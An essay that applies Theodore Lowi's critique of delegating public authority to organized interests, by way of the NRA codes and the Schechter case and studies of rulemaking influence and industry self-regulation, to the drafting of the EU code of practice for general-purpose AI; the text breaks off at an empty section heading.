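# Theodore Lowi's critique of interest-group liberalism and the codes that AI companies help to write

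## Lowi's argument against sharing public authority with organized interests

Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist who died in 2017, argued that the United States government had handed much of its authority to private groups. Congress passed vague laws, agencies bargained with the groups those laws affected, and the bargains became public policy. Lowi called the belief behind this practice interest-group liberalism, the view that government should let organized interests define policy and then ratify their agreements. He first made the case in a journal article, *The Public Philosophy* (Lowi, 1967), and expanded it in a 1969 book, *The End of Liberalism*, which he revised in 1979 and Norton reissued in 2009.

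The argument bears on who should write the rules for AI companies, a question that governments now face. Legislators, a public agency, or the companies themselves can write them, and most real arrangements are mixtures. Under the European Union's AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary document that providers (companies that develop AI models and place them on the market) may use to show that they meet their legal duties. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In co-regulation, law sets the duty, non-state parties help to write the detail, and a public body approves or enforces it. A self-regulatory organization is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. Companies have some role in making the rules under all of these arrangements, but the size of that role varies greatly.

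### The theory of groups

Lowi criticized pluralism, the theory that competition among many groups disperses power and produces acceptable policy. The theory was nearly orthodox among American political scientists in the mid-twentieth century. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, pluralists hoped that competition among interest groups would do for politics what competition among firms does for the economy, but nobody had worked out what the political equivalent of economic efficiency would be.

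Pluralists liked to cite James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist*, No. 10, that a large republic would contain many factions and that they would check one another. Lowi noticed that they quoted Madison's definition of a faction without its ending. Madison had meant a group whose common passion or interest was "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community. Without those words, the definition covers any group of people who want the same thing and gives no reason to worry about factions.

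Lowi did not doubt that organized interests had power, but he complained that officials and intellectuals had added to that power a "belief in their virtue". He attributed three assumptions to interest-group liberals. The first was that each interest is so uniform that its elected leaders can speak for every member. The second was that organized groups cover nearly every part of life, so each group pressing a claim will face another to answer it. The third was that government's job is to give the groups access, above all the best-organized ones, and then ratify whatever their leaders settle among themselves. *Interest Group Pluralism*, a teaching outline from Southern Methodist University, gives nearly the same premises and draws the conclusion Lowi strongly objected to, that the public interest is simply the balance the groups reach.

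The economist John Kenneth Galbraith defended the assumption that groups check one another, which he called "countervailing power". Workers organize against employers, for example, and retailers against manufacturers. Galbraith conceded that such opposition does not always appear, and held that government should then help to create it. Lowi thought this concession undermined Galbraith's argument. If officials must organize the opposing group, they have created the balance themselves and still need a reason for choosing it over another.

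Lowi gave a historical explanation for why the belief took hold when it did. In 1800 the federal government employed fewer than one civilian for every 2,000 citizens; by 1962 it employed 13 for every 1,000. For most of the time between, supporters of each new program had to win an argument about whether government should act at all. The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program of economic intervention in the 1930s, settled that argument in favor of action, and Lowi dated the end of the debate to 1937. But the debate had also been where Americans asked what justified a use of public power, and no other debate replaced it. Interest-group liberalism filled the gap. Politicians found it convenient because it let them avoid choosing between powerful claimants and present a command as an agreement. Lowi wrote that the arrangement encouraged a sense that "power need not be power at all, nor control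 control".

### From a vague law to a private bargain

The process starts with delegation, a legislature's grant of power to an agency or private body to make or apply rules. Congress passes a law that names a problem and assigns it to an agency, but states no rule for deciding cases. The law may tell the agency only to act "in the public interest" or to require what is "reasonable". Officials cannot apply such a phrase until someone decides what it means. They also need information and political support, and they bargain with the groups that have the largest stake in the program because those groups can offer both. Groups with staff, money and a settled membership take part, while people without an organization mostly don't. The agency then issues the result under its own authority, and Congress leaves it alone because the parties it hears from are content.

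According to Norton's summary of *The End of Liberalism*, the agencies became captives of the groups over time, and the groups then helped to shape new policies that tightened their hold. In *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990), James Q. Wilson, a critic of Lowi who nonetheless thought the book important, restated its central claim that administrators' relations with groups determine how they use their discretion, and that popular choice has little to do with it.

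Farm policy was one of Lowi's standard examples. Congress gave the Department of Agriculture broad powers over prices, credit and land use, and local committees elected by farmers did much of the work. According to Time's *Perils of Pluralism*, a review of the 1969 edition, Lowi thought that blocs of farmers, rather than the federal government, determined the department's policies. Taxpayers and people who bought food also paid for the programs but did not elect the committees, which is a problem even if a farmer might reasonably call the arrangement self-government.

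Lowi listed three harms. The first, and the most important to his argument, is the weakening of popular control. Voters can remove a legislator, but under these arrangements the legislator did not make the decision. A program that governs itself becomes a center of power that elected officials struggle to redirect. Debate also narrows, because the specialists who discuss how well the program runs all depend on it and don't ask whether it should exist. In his harshest line on the subject, Lowi wrote that such programs make "conflict of interest a principle of government rather than a criminal act".

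Lowi also objected that sharing authority creates privilege. Once officials recognize a group as the voice of its sector, the group acquires some of the state's standing, and rivals and dissenting members find it much harder to challenge. Lowi saw this even in programs for the poor. In the War on Poverty, Lyndon Johnson's antipoverty campaign of the 1960s, officials set out to organize the poor so that they would be represented when decisions were made. Lowi feared that recruiting leaders early would create a new privileged layer before it relieved any poverty, and perhaps without ever relieving it. His last objection was that sharing authority makes government resist change, which he called conservatism. Agencies and groups that have reached a settlement defend it, whatever their politics and whether or not the program is still useful.

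In the last chapter of *The End of Liberalism*, Lowi broadened his criticism. He argued that a government that works by bargaining cannot plan, because planning means setting priorities and keeping to them when a powerful interest objects. He also argued that it cannot achieve justice. Judging whether a decision is just requires comparing it with a general rule that the official was trying to follow, but a bargain follows no rule, so one can ask only whether the parties accepted it. Finally, because insiders find informal agreement quicker and more pleasant, bargaining wears away the formal procedures, such as hearings, votes and published rules, that let outsiders see a decision coming and contest it.

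Evidence bears on some of these claims more than others. How often organized groups get their way is a factual question, and political scientists have disputed the answer. The point about justice is closer to a definition. Someone who thinks politics can offer no justice beyond a fair process among fair representatives will not accept it, and no study of agencies would settle the disagreement.

### The industry codes of 1933–35

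Lowi wrote in a footnote that the National Recovery Administration was "the most extreme instance of delegation of sovereignty to groups". Roosevelt set up the agency in 1933, in the depths of the Great Depression. Greve (2023) explains in *Delegation in Context* that the New Dealers blamed the slump on overproduction and wanted to protect industries from ruinous competition by organizing them into cartels and propping up prices. Roosevelt sent the bill to Congress on May 17, and the House passed it within a week. The Senate approved it by only 46 votes to 39, after opponents warned that it would put government in the hands of big business.

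The statute, the U.S. Congress' *An Act To encourage national industrial recovery* (1933), allowed trade associations to propose "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. The President could approve a code if he found that the association was open to members and truly representative, that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms, and that it would tend to carry out the policy of the Act. The Act stated that policy in a long paragraph of aims, including fuller use of industrial capacity, more purchasing power, less unemployment and the conservation of natural resources. The President could add conditions or exemptions as he saw fit. If he judged that an industry without a code had abuses, he could write one himself.

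According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *National Recovery Review Board*, the groups that drafted the codes included members of labor, business and consumers. The Act also guaranteed a hearing to people at other stages of the economic process whose welfare a code affected. But trade and industrial associations held the right to apply for a code. Congress did set its own rule on one subject, requiring every code to guarantee employees the right to organize and to bargain collectively through representatives they chose.

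An approved code was law for the whole industry, including firms that had opposed it. Each violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500, and each day it continued counted as a new offense. Federal courts could order firms to comply. In return, conduct that followed a code was exempt from the antitrust laws. VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933* notes that the law would ordinarily have prohibited so much cooperation among competitors. The agency approved some 746 codes in two years, by Greve's account, and prohibited between 4,000 and 5,000 business practices.

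One of these codes covered live poultry in and around New York City. Its sponsors were trade associations that represented about 350 wholesale firms, 150 retail shops and 21 commission agencies, roughly 90 percent of the business. Roosevelt approved it in April 1934. The code set a forty-hour week for most workers and a minimum wage of fifty cents an hour. It also required "straight killing", which meant that a butcher who bought from a slaughterhouse had to take the birds in a coop as they came and could not pick out the good ones. The industry chose an advisory committee that helped run the code, and the official supervisor could take office only with that committee's approval.

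The Schechter family ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A federal trial court convicted them on eighteen counts of breaking the code and one of conspiracy. Ten of the eighteen were for letting customers choose individual chickens.

In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the government presented the industry codes as cooperation among businesses. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered for the U.S. Supreme Court that the codes were laws, "binding equally those who assent and those who do not assent", and that only Congress could make such laws or set the standards for making them.

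The government also argued that each industry's representatives knew its problems best and had written rules they considered fair. Hughes accepted that Congress could draw on such knowledge, and cited earlier laws that had adopted miners' local customs and a technical standard for railroad cars. But he held that this expertise did not allow Congress to give trade associations the power to legislate. Such a delegation, he wrote, was "unknown to our law".

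Hughes thought the President's approval could not turn a private proposal into valid law, because Congress had given the President no standard for judging one. The Act did not define fair competition, and the findings it required concerned who had proposed the code and whether it encouraged monopoly. Outside those limits, the proponents could "roam at will" and the President could accept or refuse their proposals as he pleased. Hughes contrasted this with the Federal Trade Commission, which also worked under a broad phrase, "unfair methods of competition", but had to apply it case by case, with a formal complaint, a hearing, findings based on evidence and review by a court.

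The Court also held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not reach the Schechters' local chicken sales, so the code would have failed against them even under a well-drafted statute. The decision came on May 27, 1935, about three weeks before the code provisions were due to expire.

Lawyers disagree about what the case stands for. Most cite it for the requirement that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. Greve argues that the justices asked more broadly how much power Congress had given away, of what kind, to whom, and with what legal safeguards. If he is right, a loosely worded law that set up a modern scheme like the codes might be acceptable when accompanied by hearings, a record and judicial review. Lowi was stricter. He wanted the standard in the statute and did not think good procedure afterward excused its absence.

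### Lowi's remedies, and how they differ from curing capture

Lowi proposed replacing interest-group liberalism with juridical democracy, meaning government by clear statutes and formal rules instead of bargaining under vague ones. It rested on what he called the Schechter rule, which holds that a law delegating power without adequate standards is invalid. Courts would have had to revive this rule. Greve notes that the Supreme Court has struck down a federal statute for delegating legislative power to the executive in only two cases, *Schechter* and one from the same year about oil shipments.

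Lowi did not expect Congress to foresee everything, so he also wanted agencies to adopt formal rules early in a program. An agency that decides case by case can go for years without revealing how it interprets the law. A general rule published at the start makes that interpretation public and gives Congress something definite to correct. His other proposal, already in the 1967 article, was that each program's founding statute expire after a fixed term of five to ten years unless Congress renewed it. Groups would still lobby under these proposals, but they would have to do more of it in the legislature, before the rule existed, where opponents and reporters could watch.

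A time limit cannot do much by itself. Congress limited the Recovery Act's code provisions to two years, but they still lacked a standard while they were in effect.

Lowi thought that agencies often fell into regulatory capture, serving the industries they regulated instead of the public, but he traced this to laws that gave the agencies no rule to apply. Suppose an agency had incorruptible staff and seated consumers, workers and small firms alongside the large companies. This would largely satisfy someone worried only about capture. Lowi would still object, because the participants would be making the law by agreement among themselves, and a citizen who took no part would have no rule to hold them to. If Congress instead openly wrote a favor to an industry into a precise statute, Lowi could object to the policy, but voters would know what had happened and whom to blame.

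The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. Reformers who want to prevent capture include more groups in decisions, disclose meetings and restrict officials from taking jobs in the industry. Lowi expected wider participation under a vague law to produce more privileged groups, and he would have started by making the law more precise.

### Four questions for a set of rules

The four questions below are a reconstruction from Lowi's work, worded to apply to a code of practice or a company's pledge as well as a federal program. Lowi did not write about AI companies, and he never reduced his argument to a test.

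1. Does the law itself state the rule? Someone who reads only the statute should be able to tell roughly what conduct it requires. "Fair competition" failed on this score, while the Recovery Act's guarantee of collective bargaining came much closer.

2. Who drafts the detail? The person who writes the first text and decides which changes to accept has a different kind of influence from someone who sends in comments. With the poultry code, trade associations sponsored the text and the industry's committee then helped to administer it.

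3. Who is absent? Lowi doubted that organized groups cover every interest that a policy touches. Attendance lists are therefore only a beginning; one also has to ask who will live with the rules and has no organization to send.

4. Can a public body refuse or rewrite the result? This means legal power, and also the staff and knowledge to use it. Roosevelt could reject any code or change its terms, and the Supreme Court still struck the scheme down, because Congress had given him no standard for deciding when he should. A yes here does not make up for a no to the question about the law.

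## What political scientists accepted, disputed and measured

Early critics of *The End of Liberalism* argued mostly about its reasoning and its history. Later case studies found that Washington worked in more complicated ways than Lowi had described, and by the 2000s scholars were counting whose requests agencies granted. Finding a flaw in Lowi's reasoning doesn't show how often agencies ratify private bargains. Counting rules can, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is legitimate.

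### Disputes over the theory and the remedy

*Le pluralisme* (1971), an early reply in the Canadian Journal of Political Science whose subtitle calls Lowi's attack a botched killing, argues that he wrongly blamed pluralist theory for interest-group liberalism. In its account, interest-group liberals glorify organized groups and ignore everyone else, believe that the groups' claims naturally harmonize, and appeal to the public interest. Very little of that comes from the group theory of politics. The work of the theory's founders gives this reply some support. Arthur Bentley denied in 1908 that society as a whole has an interest apart from those of its groups. David Truman argued in 1951 that officials must reckon with "potential groups", people who share an interest but have not yet organized.

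The reply damages Lowi's account of where the belief came from more than his account of what officials did, because a secretary of agriculture can act on a crude version of a theory even if no scholar ever held that version. The article's historical objection is more serious. It argues that the New Deal followed an old pattern of American politics in parceling out power to minorities. If so, Lowi put the turning point in the wrong place, and his remedy would restore a kind of government that the country had seldom had. The article also calls the remedy "politically naïve".

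In 1990 *PS*, a journal of the American Political Science Association, published several essays on Lowi's book. Mark Petracca, in *Politics Beyond The End of Liberalism* (1990), admired its ambition but found it "occasionally ambiguous, ahistorical, assuming, and utopian". He noted that several scholars had attacked pluralism before Lowi, and that a wholly successful attack would have left little to discuss twenty years later. By Petracca's count, citations of the book rose from 40 in 1971 to a peak of 74 in 1981, and had not fallen below 44 since the early 1970s.

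The charge of utopianism has some force. When Lowi was asked about self-interest at a conference in March 1990, he conceded that Americans were "a society based on greed". His remedy requires legislators from that society to settle hard questions they prefer to avoid. Only the courts could have made them do it, and since 1935 the courts had not struck down a federal statute for leaving such questions unsettled.

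James Q. Wilson's essay, *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*, raises another difficulty. Lowi would have confined the federal government to practices for which it could write "a clear and authoritative rule of law". Wilson compared him with Albert Dicey, a British legal scholar who had opposed administrative law because he thought it would let the welfare state grow, but saw no sign that Lowi objected to the welfare state. A strict demand for clear standards would nonetheless block many programs that Lowi's fellow liberals wanted, because a coalition large enough to pass a law can often agree only on vague wording. Lowi's book implies in reply that a majority unable to agree on a rule has not yet decided anything.

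Robert Spitzer defended Lowi's book in *Liberalism and Juridical Democracy, or What's Interesting About Interest Group Liberalism* (1990). He thought Lowi was largely right, but said the book mattered because it was provocative and useful to practitioners as well as scholars. Spitzer opened with David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who tried to eliminate subsidies to farmers and businesses and wrote a memoir about failing. Stockman's failure fits Lowi's claim that established programs are hard to change whoever wins the election, although a budget cut can fail for many other reasons.

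### The case for flexible authority

Mashaw (1985), a scholar of administrative law, defended delegation more fully in *Prodelegation*, arguing that administrators should make political decisions. Congress finds statutes hard to pass and hard to amend, so a precise law can bind the country to the preferences of a majority that no longer exists. A broad law lets a newly elected president change an agency's course. Voters can also punish a legislator for supporting a vague law, because the vote is public even if the law's consequences are uncertain.

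Lowi's argument implies that a presidential election gives voters too little control over individual programs, because they choose one person to direct hundreds of them, and the groups around each program are still there when that person leaves. Mashaw and Lowi both had reason to worry about old statutes, but Mashaw would let agencies adapt them, while Lowi would let them expire unless a current majority voted to renew them.

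Presidents do have ways to control agencies. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. In a review of the research, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, Yackee (2019) reports that the office suggested changes to about three-quarters of the draft rules in one dataset. Where groups lobbied during the final review, the text changed by 18 percent on average between 2005 and 2011. Some of these changes presumably reflected the presidential direction that Mashaw wanted. But in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations under White House review and found that change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. They found no such pattern for public interest groups. Presidential review therefore gives voters indirect control over agencies,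 but it also gives organized interests another place to bargain.

Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, defended rules that public and private parties negotiate and keep revising. The political theorist Peter Levine compares their position with Lowi's in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*. Dorf and Sabel thought national life was too complex and volatile for a legislature to govern by grand declarations. They argued that New Deal agencies had copied the large centralized firms of their day, such as General Motors. Toyota later outdid those firms by letting small teams choose their own methods for beating a benchmark. On this model, government would leave decisions to communities and voluntary groups, which would have to share what they learned and comply with democratic principles.

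Lowi did not object to revising rules. He wanted agencies to codify them over time, condensing all the provisions on a subject into one orderly text. But his argument counts against a benchmark that is not backed by law. Improvement has to be judged by some measure, and when the measure is safety, someone has to decide how much safety is enough. In Levine's summary of Lowi's case, science cannot answer a question such as "what is safe?", and consensus standards developed by industry may be too lax or may exclude competitors.

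Dorf and Sabel's argument is strongest when a subject changes faster than a legislature can act, because a precise statute may then require the wrong thing for years. If lawmakers can fix the goal and leave only the methods open, a government could have most of Lowi's rule and most of the experimentation. But it has to give up some of one or the other when nobody yet knows what the goal should be in practice.

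### From closed alliances to open networks

Many of Lowi's examples came from programs in which an agency, a congressional committee and a lobby dealt with one another for years and kept outsiders away. Political scientists called this arrangement an iron triangle. In a 1978 essay reprinted in *The Relationship Between Politics and Administration*, Hugh Heclo called the idea "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". Scholars had based the idea largely on early studies of farm, water and public works policy. On newer questions, such as abortion, energy and consumer protection, Heclo found it nearly impossible to say who was in control.

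Heclo instead described what he called issue networks, groups of people who follow a policy question closely and know one another through it. They include lobbyists, professors, congressional staff and activists. Members come and go, and many care more about the issue than about material gain. His best example was Jimmy Carter's energy plan. Experts with ties to the conservation movement drafted it and largely bypassed the economists, which led to last-minute amendments. Once Congress took it up, tax reformers, nuclear power specialists and civil rights groups interested in jobs joined the argument, and nobody could turn them into a coalition.

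Heclo thought that networks were layered over the triangles and sometimes reached into them, but would not replace them. Time's review of Lowi's book had mentioned the Army Corps of Engineers, which responded to the demands of local developers. According to Heclo, the Corps, once the "picturebook example" of closed control, had been drawn into environmental politics by 1978. He also thought that officials gained room to maneuver. A secretary of labor still had to listen to the unions, but could now also seek support from minority groups, consumer groups and local officials.

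Heclo's argument corrects Lowi's account of how groups keep control, but it offers little reassurance about democracy. Only a small minority of citizens take part in the networks, and officials who spend their days among policy experts seldom meet anyone else. Heclo thought the experts' claims and counterclaims lead other people to concede everything and believe nothing. He warned of "more group involvement and less democratic legitimacy", which comes close to Lowi's complaint. Heclo admitted that the essay is a sketch, and its examples can't establish how common either pattern was.

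In *Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America* (1987), Andrew McFarland compared the pluralism of the 1960s with "plural elitism", the theory that special interests capture particular areas of policy. He named Lowi as its most influential exponent. McFarland preferred a third model, which he called triadic and took from Wilson's work on regulation, in which organized producers normally face organized opponents and the agency acts with some independence from both. He thought this model the most advanced of the three, though unfinished, and suggested that policy areas might cycle between triadic power and plural elitism.

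If McFarland was right, Lowi mistook a possible condition of government for the normal one. One has to check in each policy area whether an organized opposition exists and whether the agency can act against the industry's wishes. Even where both are true, Lowi's objection to vague statutes still applies.

### Whose comments change the rules

American agencies usually make binding rules by a procedure that leaves a written record. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. Researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, according to the literature review in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

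Yackee and Yackee (2006), by contrast, found in *A Bias Towards Business?* that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. They analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Susan Yackee used a similar approach in a study of 40 rules from four agencies, described in her 2019 review. Coders read the comments and the proposed and final versions of each rule, then judged whether the agency had moved in the direction the commenters wanted.

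Such a comparison measures who gets what they ask for, whereas Lowi's claim was about legitimacy. An agency might accept a company's comment because the company had found a real mistake, and Yackee cautions that business influence does not by itself prove capture. Lowi would have objected to a statute that gave the agency no standard even if consumer groups were as successful as businesses. The comments also come after an agency publishes a draft, and many of the informal dealings that most concerned Lowi take place before then.

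Yackee's analysis of 40 rules and almost 1,500 comments comes closer to Lowi's mechanism. Yackee found that agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress's authorization was clear, as Lowi would have predicted. But this is only a correlation, and Congress may write clearly on just those subjects where the groups have already won or lost in the legislature.

Studies of earlier stages suggest that comments reveal only part of the groups' influence. Yackee and her colleagues studied 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 comments sent before a draft existed. They found signs that early commenters shaped the drafts and kept some unwanted rules off the agenda. *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Acs and Coglianese's work on proposals that agencies withdrew. When businesses had recently spent heavily on lobbying an agency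 and then opposed its proposal, the agency was nearly certain to withdraw it rather than revise and finish it. A study that includes only completed rules would miss these cases.

Other work gives reason to doubt that comments matter as much as the 2006 study implies. Love compared agencies' responses with the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to that text. Business does not always prevail either. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to groups, especially coalitions that represent diverse constituencies.

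*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao 2026), the most detailed recent study, examines 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency. Fan and Yao used a language model to help split the rules into separate duties, such as a deadline or an emissions threshold, and to match comments to each duty. The agency revised 69 percent of the duties that five or more commenters addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest. The difference was too uncertain to establish within a single rulemaking, and most revisions concerned duties that nobody had mentioned. Organizations dominated the comments more often where the agency only refined the wording than where it changed the substance, but this result is shaky because the researchers had to guess from a comment's title whether an organization had sent it.

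Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, in who is able to find, understand and contest a duty buried in a long rule. *DOCKET* (2026), another study of federal comments, reports data consistent with this. Industry commenters made 63 percent of their claims about economic costs and benefits, a subject that White House review obliges agencies to address, while individuals spread their claims across many subjects. These findings support Lowi's doubt that access is equal in practice. They also suggest a difficulty for a public body that invites everyone to comment on a technical text, because not everyone has the expertise to do so.

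Lowi wanted more policy disputes to be settled in the legislature. Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that members of Congress who intervene in rulemaking disproportionately side with coalitions led by private interests such as businesses. Businesses might therefore win just as often if Congress made the decisions.

### An industry code without penalties

The agencies in these studies could enforce their rules, but King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested a code that the government did not enforce. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a U.S. trade group, created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent in a decade. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than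 100 management practices.

The codes specified what firms should do but set no standard for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company choose how much to reduce. Companies assessed themselves every year and submitted a report signed by the chief executive. The program required no outside inspection, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

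King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. About 130 firms in the sample belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these firms owned roughly a third of the facilities.

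Members already polluted more than comparable firms, and they did not improve faster. In the main firm-level estimate, they improved more slowly by 0.045 points a year, where the standard deviation of annual improvement was about 0.4 points. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences among firms, the estimate stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. That test has limited power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence is therefore stronger that the program failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

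The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1989 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among nonmembers and only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have shifted outside attention to nonmembers. They also considered explanations less critical of the program. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so appeared to pollute more at the start, or they may already have made the easy reductions. The study did not measure worker accidents or how companies dealt with suppliers and customers, which the codes also covered.

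Responsible Care is a poor test of Lowi's view of legitimacy, because Congress had delegated nothing to the association and the code bound only its members. The study is more relevant to whether companies keep promises that they write and grade themselves, which is also a question about AI companies' pledges. King and Lenox contrasted the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its plant assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered one shutdown. It also had few members, and regulation limited the competition among them, so government enforcement may not explain all of its success.

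The chemical industry later changed its program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to the research that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program included third-party verification. Lenox credited the industry's general progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programs rely on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation, along with clear and impartial checks on compliance. He added that, according to a federal report, the study had directly helped improve Responsible Care.

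## The drafting record of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice resembles the American industry codes of 1933 in that legislators passed a broad law and left others to work out much of what it required. The resemblance is weaker in who did that work. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose AI models, appointed thirteen independent experts to write the EU code, and the companies that would have to follow it could only comment. Critics and defenders of the code disagree about how far those comments shaped it.

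### What the Act requires and what signing gives a provider

General-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 of the AI Act requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must test their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

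Article 53 is fairly clear about what a provider has to produce. Article 55 is vaguer, because it sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Under Article 56, which governs codes of practice, the code is supposed to cover "the type and nature of the systemic risks" as well as the procedures for managing them. That goes beyond technical detail, because it includes the kind of question Lowi wanted legislators to answer, such as whether mass discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

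According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), general-purpose AI entered the AI Act late in drafting, so the provisions on it were relatively underspecified, and formal standard-setting was too slow for the Act's deadlines. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had proposed a code of practice. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators then added it in closed talks, so a voter would have struggled to find out who had decided to delegate the details.

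A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission has said that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep their commitments, that it may take those commitments into account when setting fines, and that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. These are incentives to sign, but signing does not protect a company that breaks the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, and its preamble states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

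The Omnibus also settled whether the code could bind companies that rejected it. The original wording of Article 56, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, let the Commission approve a code by a formal act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain this phrase, but on one reading the code would have become the only way for any provider, signatory or not, to demonstrate compliance. That would have come close to the 1933 arrangement, in which an approved code bound firms that had opposed it.

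The Omnibus removed this power and left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. Lowi might have had mixed feelings. Companies that refuse the code are safer from it, but the formal act would have had to involve a committee of member-state representatives. The Commission now only has to publish an assessment of the code after considering the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states also sit. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can still write common rules.

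### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office called for participants on July 30, 2024, nine months before the Act's deadline for a finished code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an account from March 2025, reports that nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting in September. The thirteen experts chaired four working groups without pay. Most of them were computer scientists or researchers on AI governance, and two law professors drafted the copyright rules. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took written and spoken comments on each. The final text appeared on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

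The participants never voted on the text, and the chairs sometimes adopted rules that most participants disliked. A company that wanted a clause in the European code had to persuade someone else to write it. This process differed greatly from that of the New York poultry code, which the industry's own trade associations sponsored.

Providers had better opportunities to persuade than anyone else. Beginning in October 2024, the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs because they were the "main addressees" of the code. Article 56 partly supports this arrangement. It lets the AI Office invite providers to "participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". Providers also know the most about how their models work, but in *Schechter* the Supreme Court treated such expertise as a reason to consult an industry, not to let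 it make law.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl from April 2025, describes unequal access to the drafting. The two groups, which campaign against corporate influence on policy, interviewed insiders, some anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organizations to take part. Fifteen U.S. companies made up almost half the list for the provider workshops, which implies a list of a little over thirty.

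The other 350 or so organizations attended working groups and crowded online plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand, which other participants voted on. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources told the investigators that officials sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Sources also said that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalled officials saying then that only minor changes were still possible.

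This account comes mostly from people who were unhappy with the process, and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions before they published. But the Commission's own description confirms that the separate workshops took place. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press in June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati further alleged that a few leading U.S. companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. No new public draft had appeared since March, so other participants could not have known what those companies were responding to.

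Anyone could ask a chair for a meeting, and at least one chair kept a public record. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* covers the meetings Alexander Peukert held as co-chair of the work on copyright. Article 56 does not require such a record.

The investigation also looked at the AI Office's consultants, a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Wavestone had helped deploy Microsoft's AI assistant in French companies, and the Centre counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consortium handled meetings and communications and summarized written comments for the drafting. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically create a conflict of interest, but might be problematic "from a political,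 democratic or representative point of view".

Even a fair procedure would have favored organizations with large staffs. The chairs published the third draft on March 11, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until March 30 to comment in writing. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some who praised the process as inclusive still saw its speed and technical difficulty as barriers. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process. Lowi worried about people with no organization. Here, people whom an AI model might treat unfairly depended on groups that did exist, but some of those groups could barely keep up.

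### The clause on large-scale illegal discrimination

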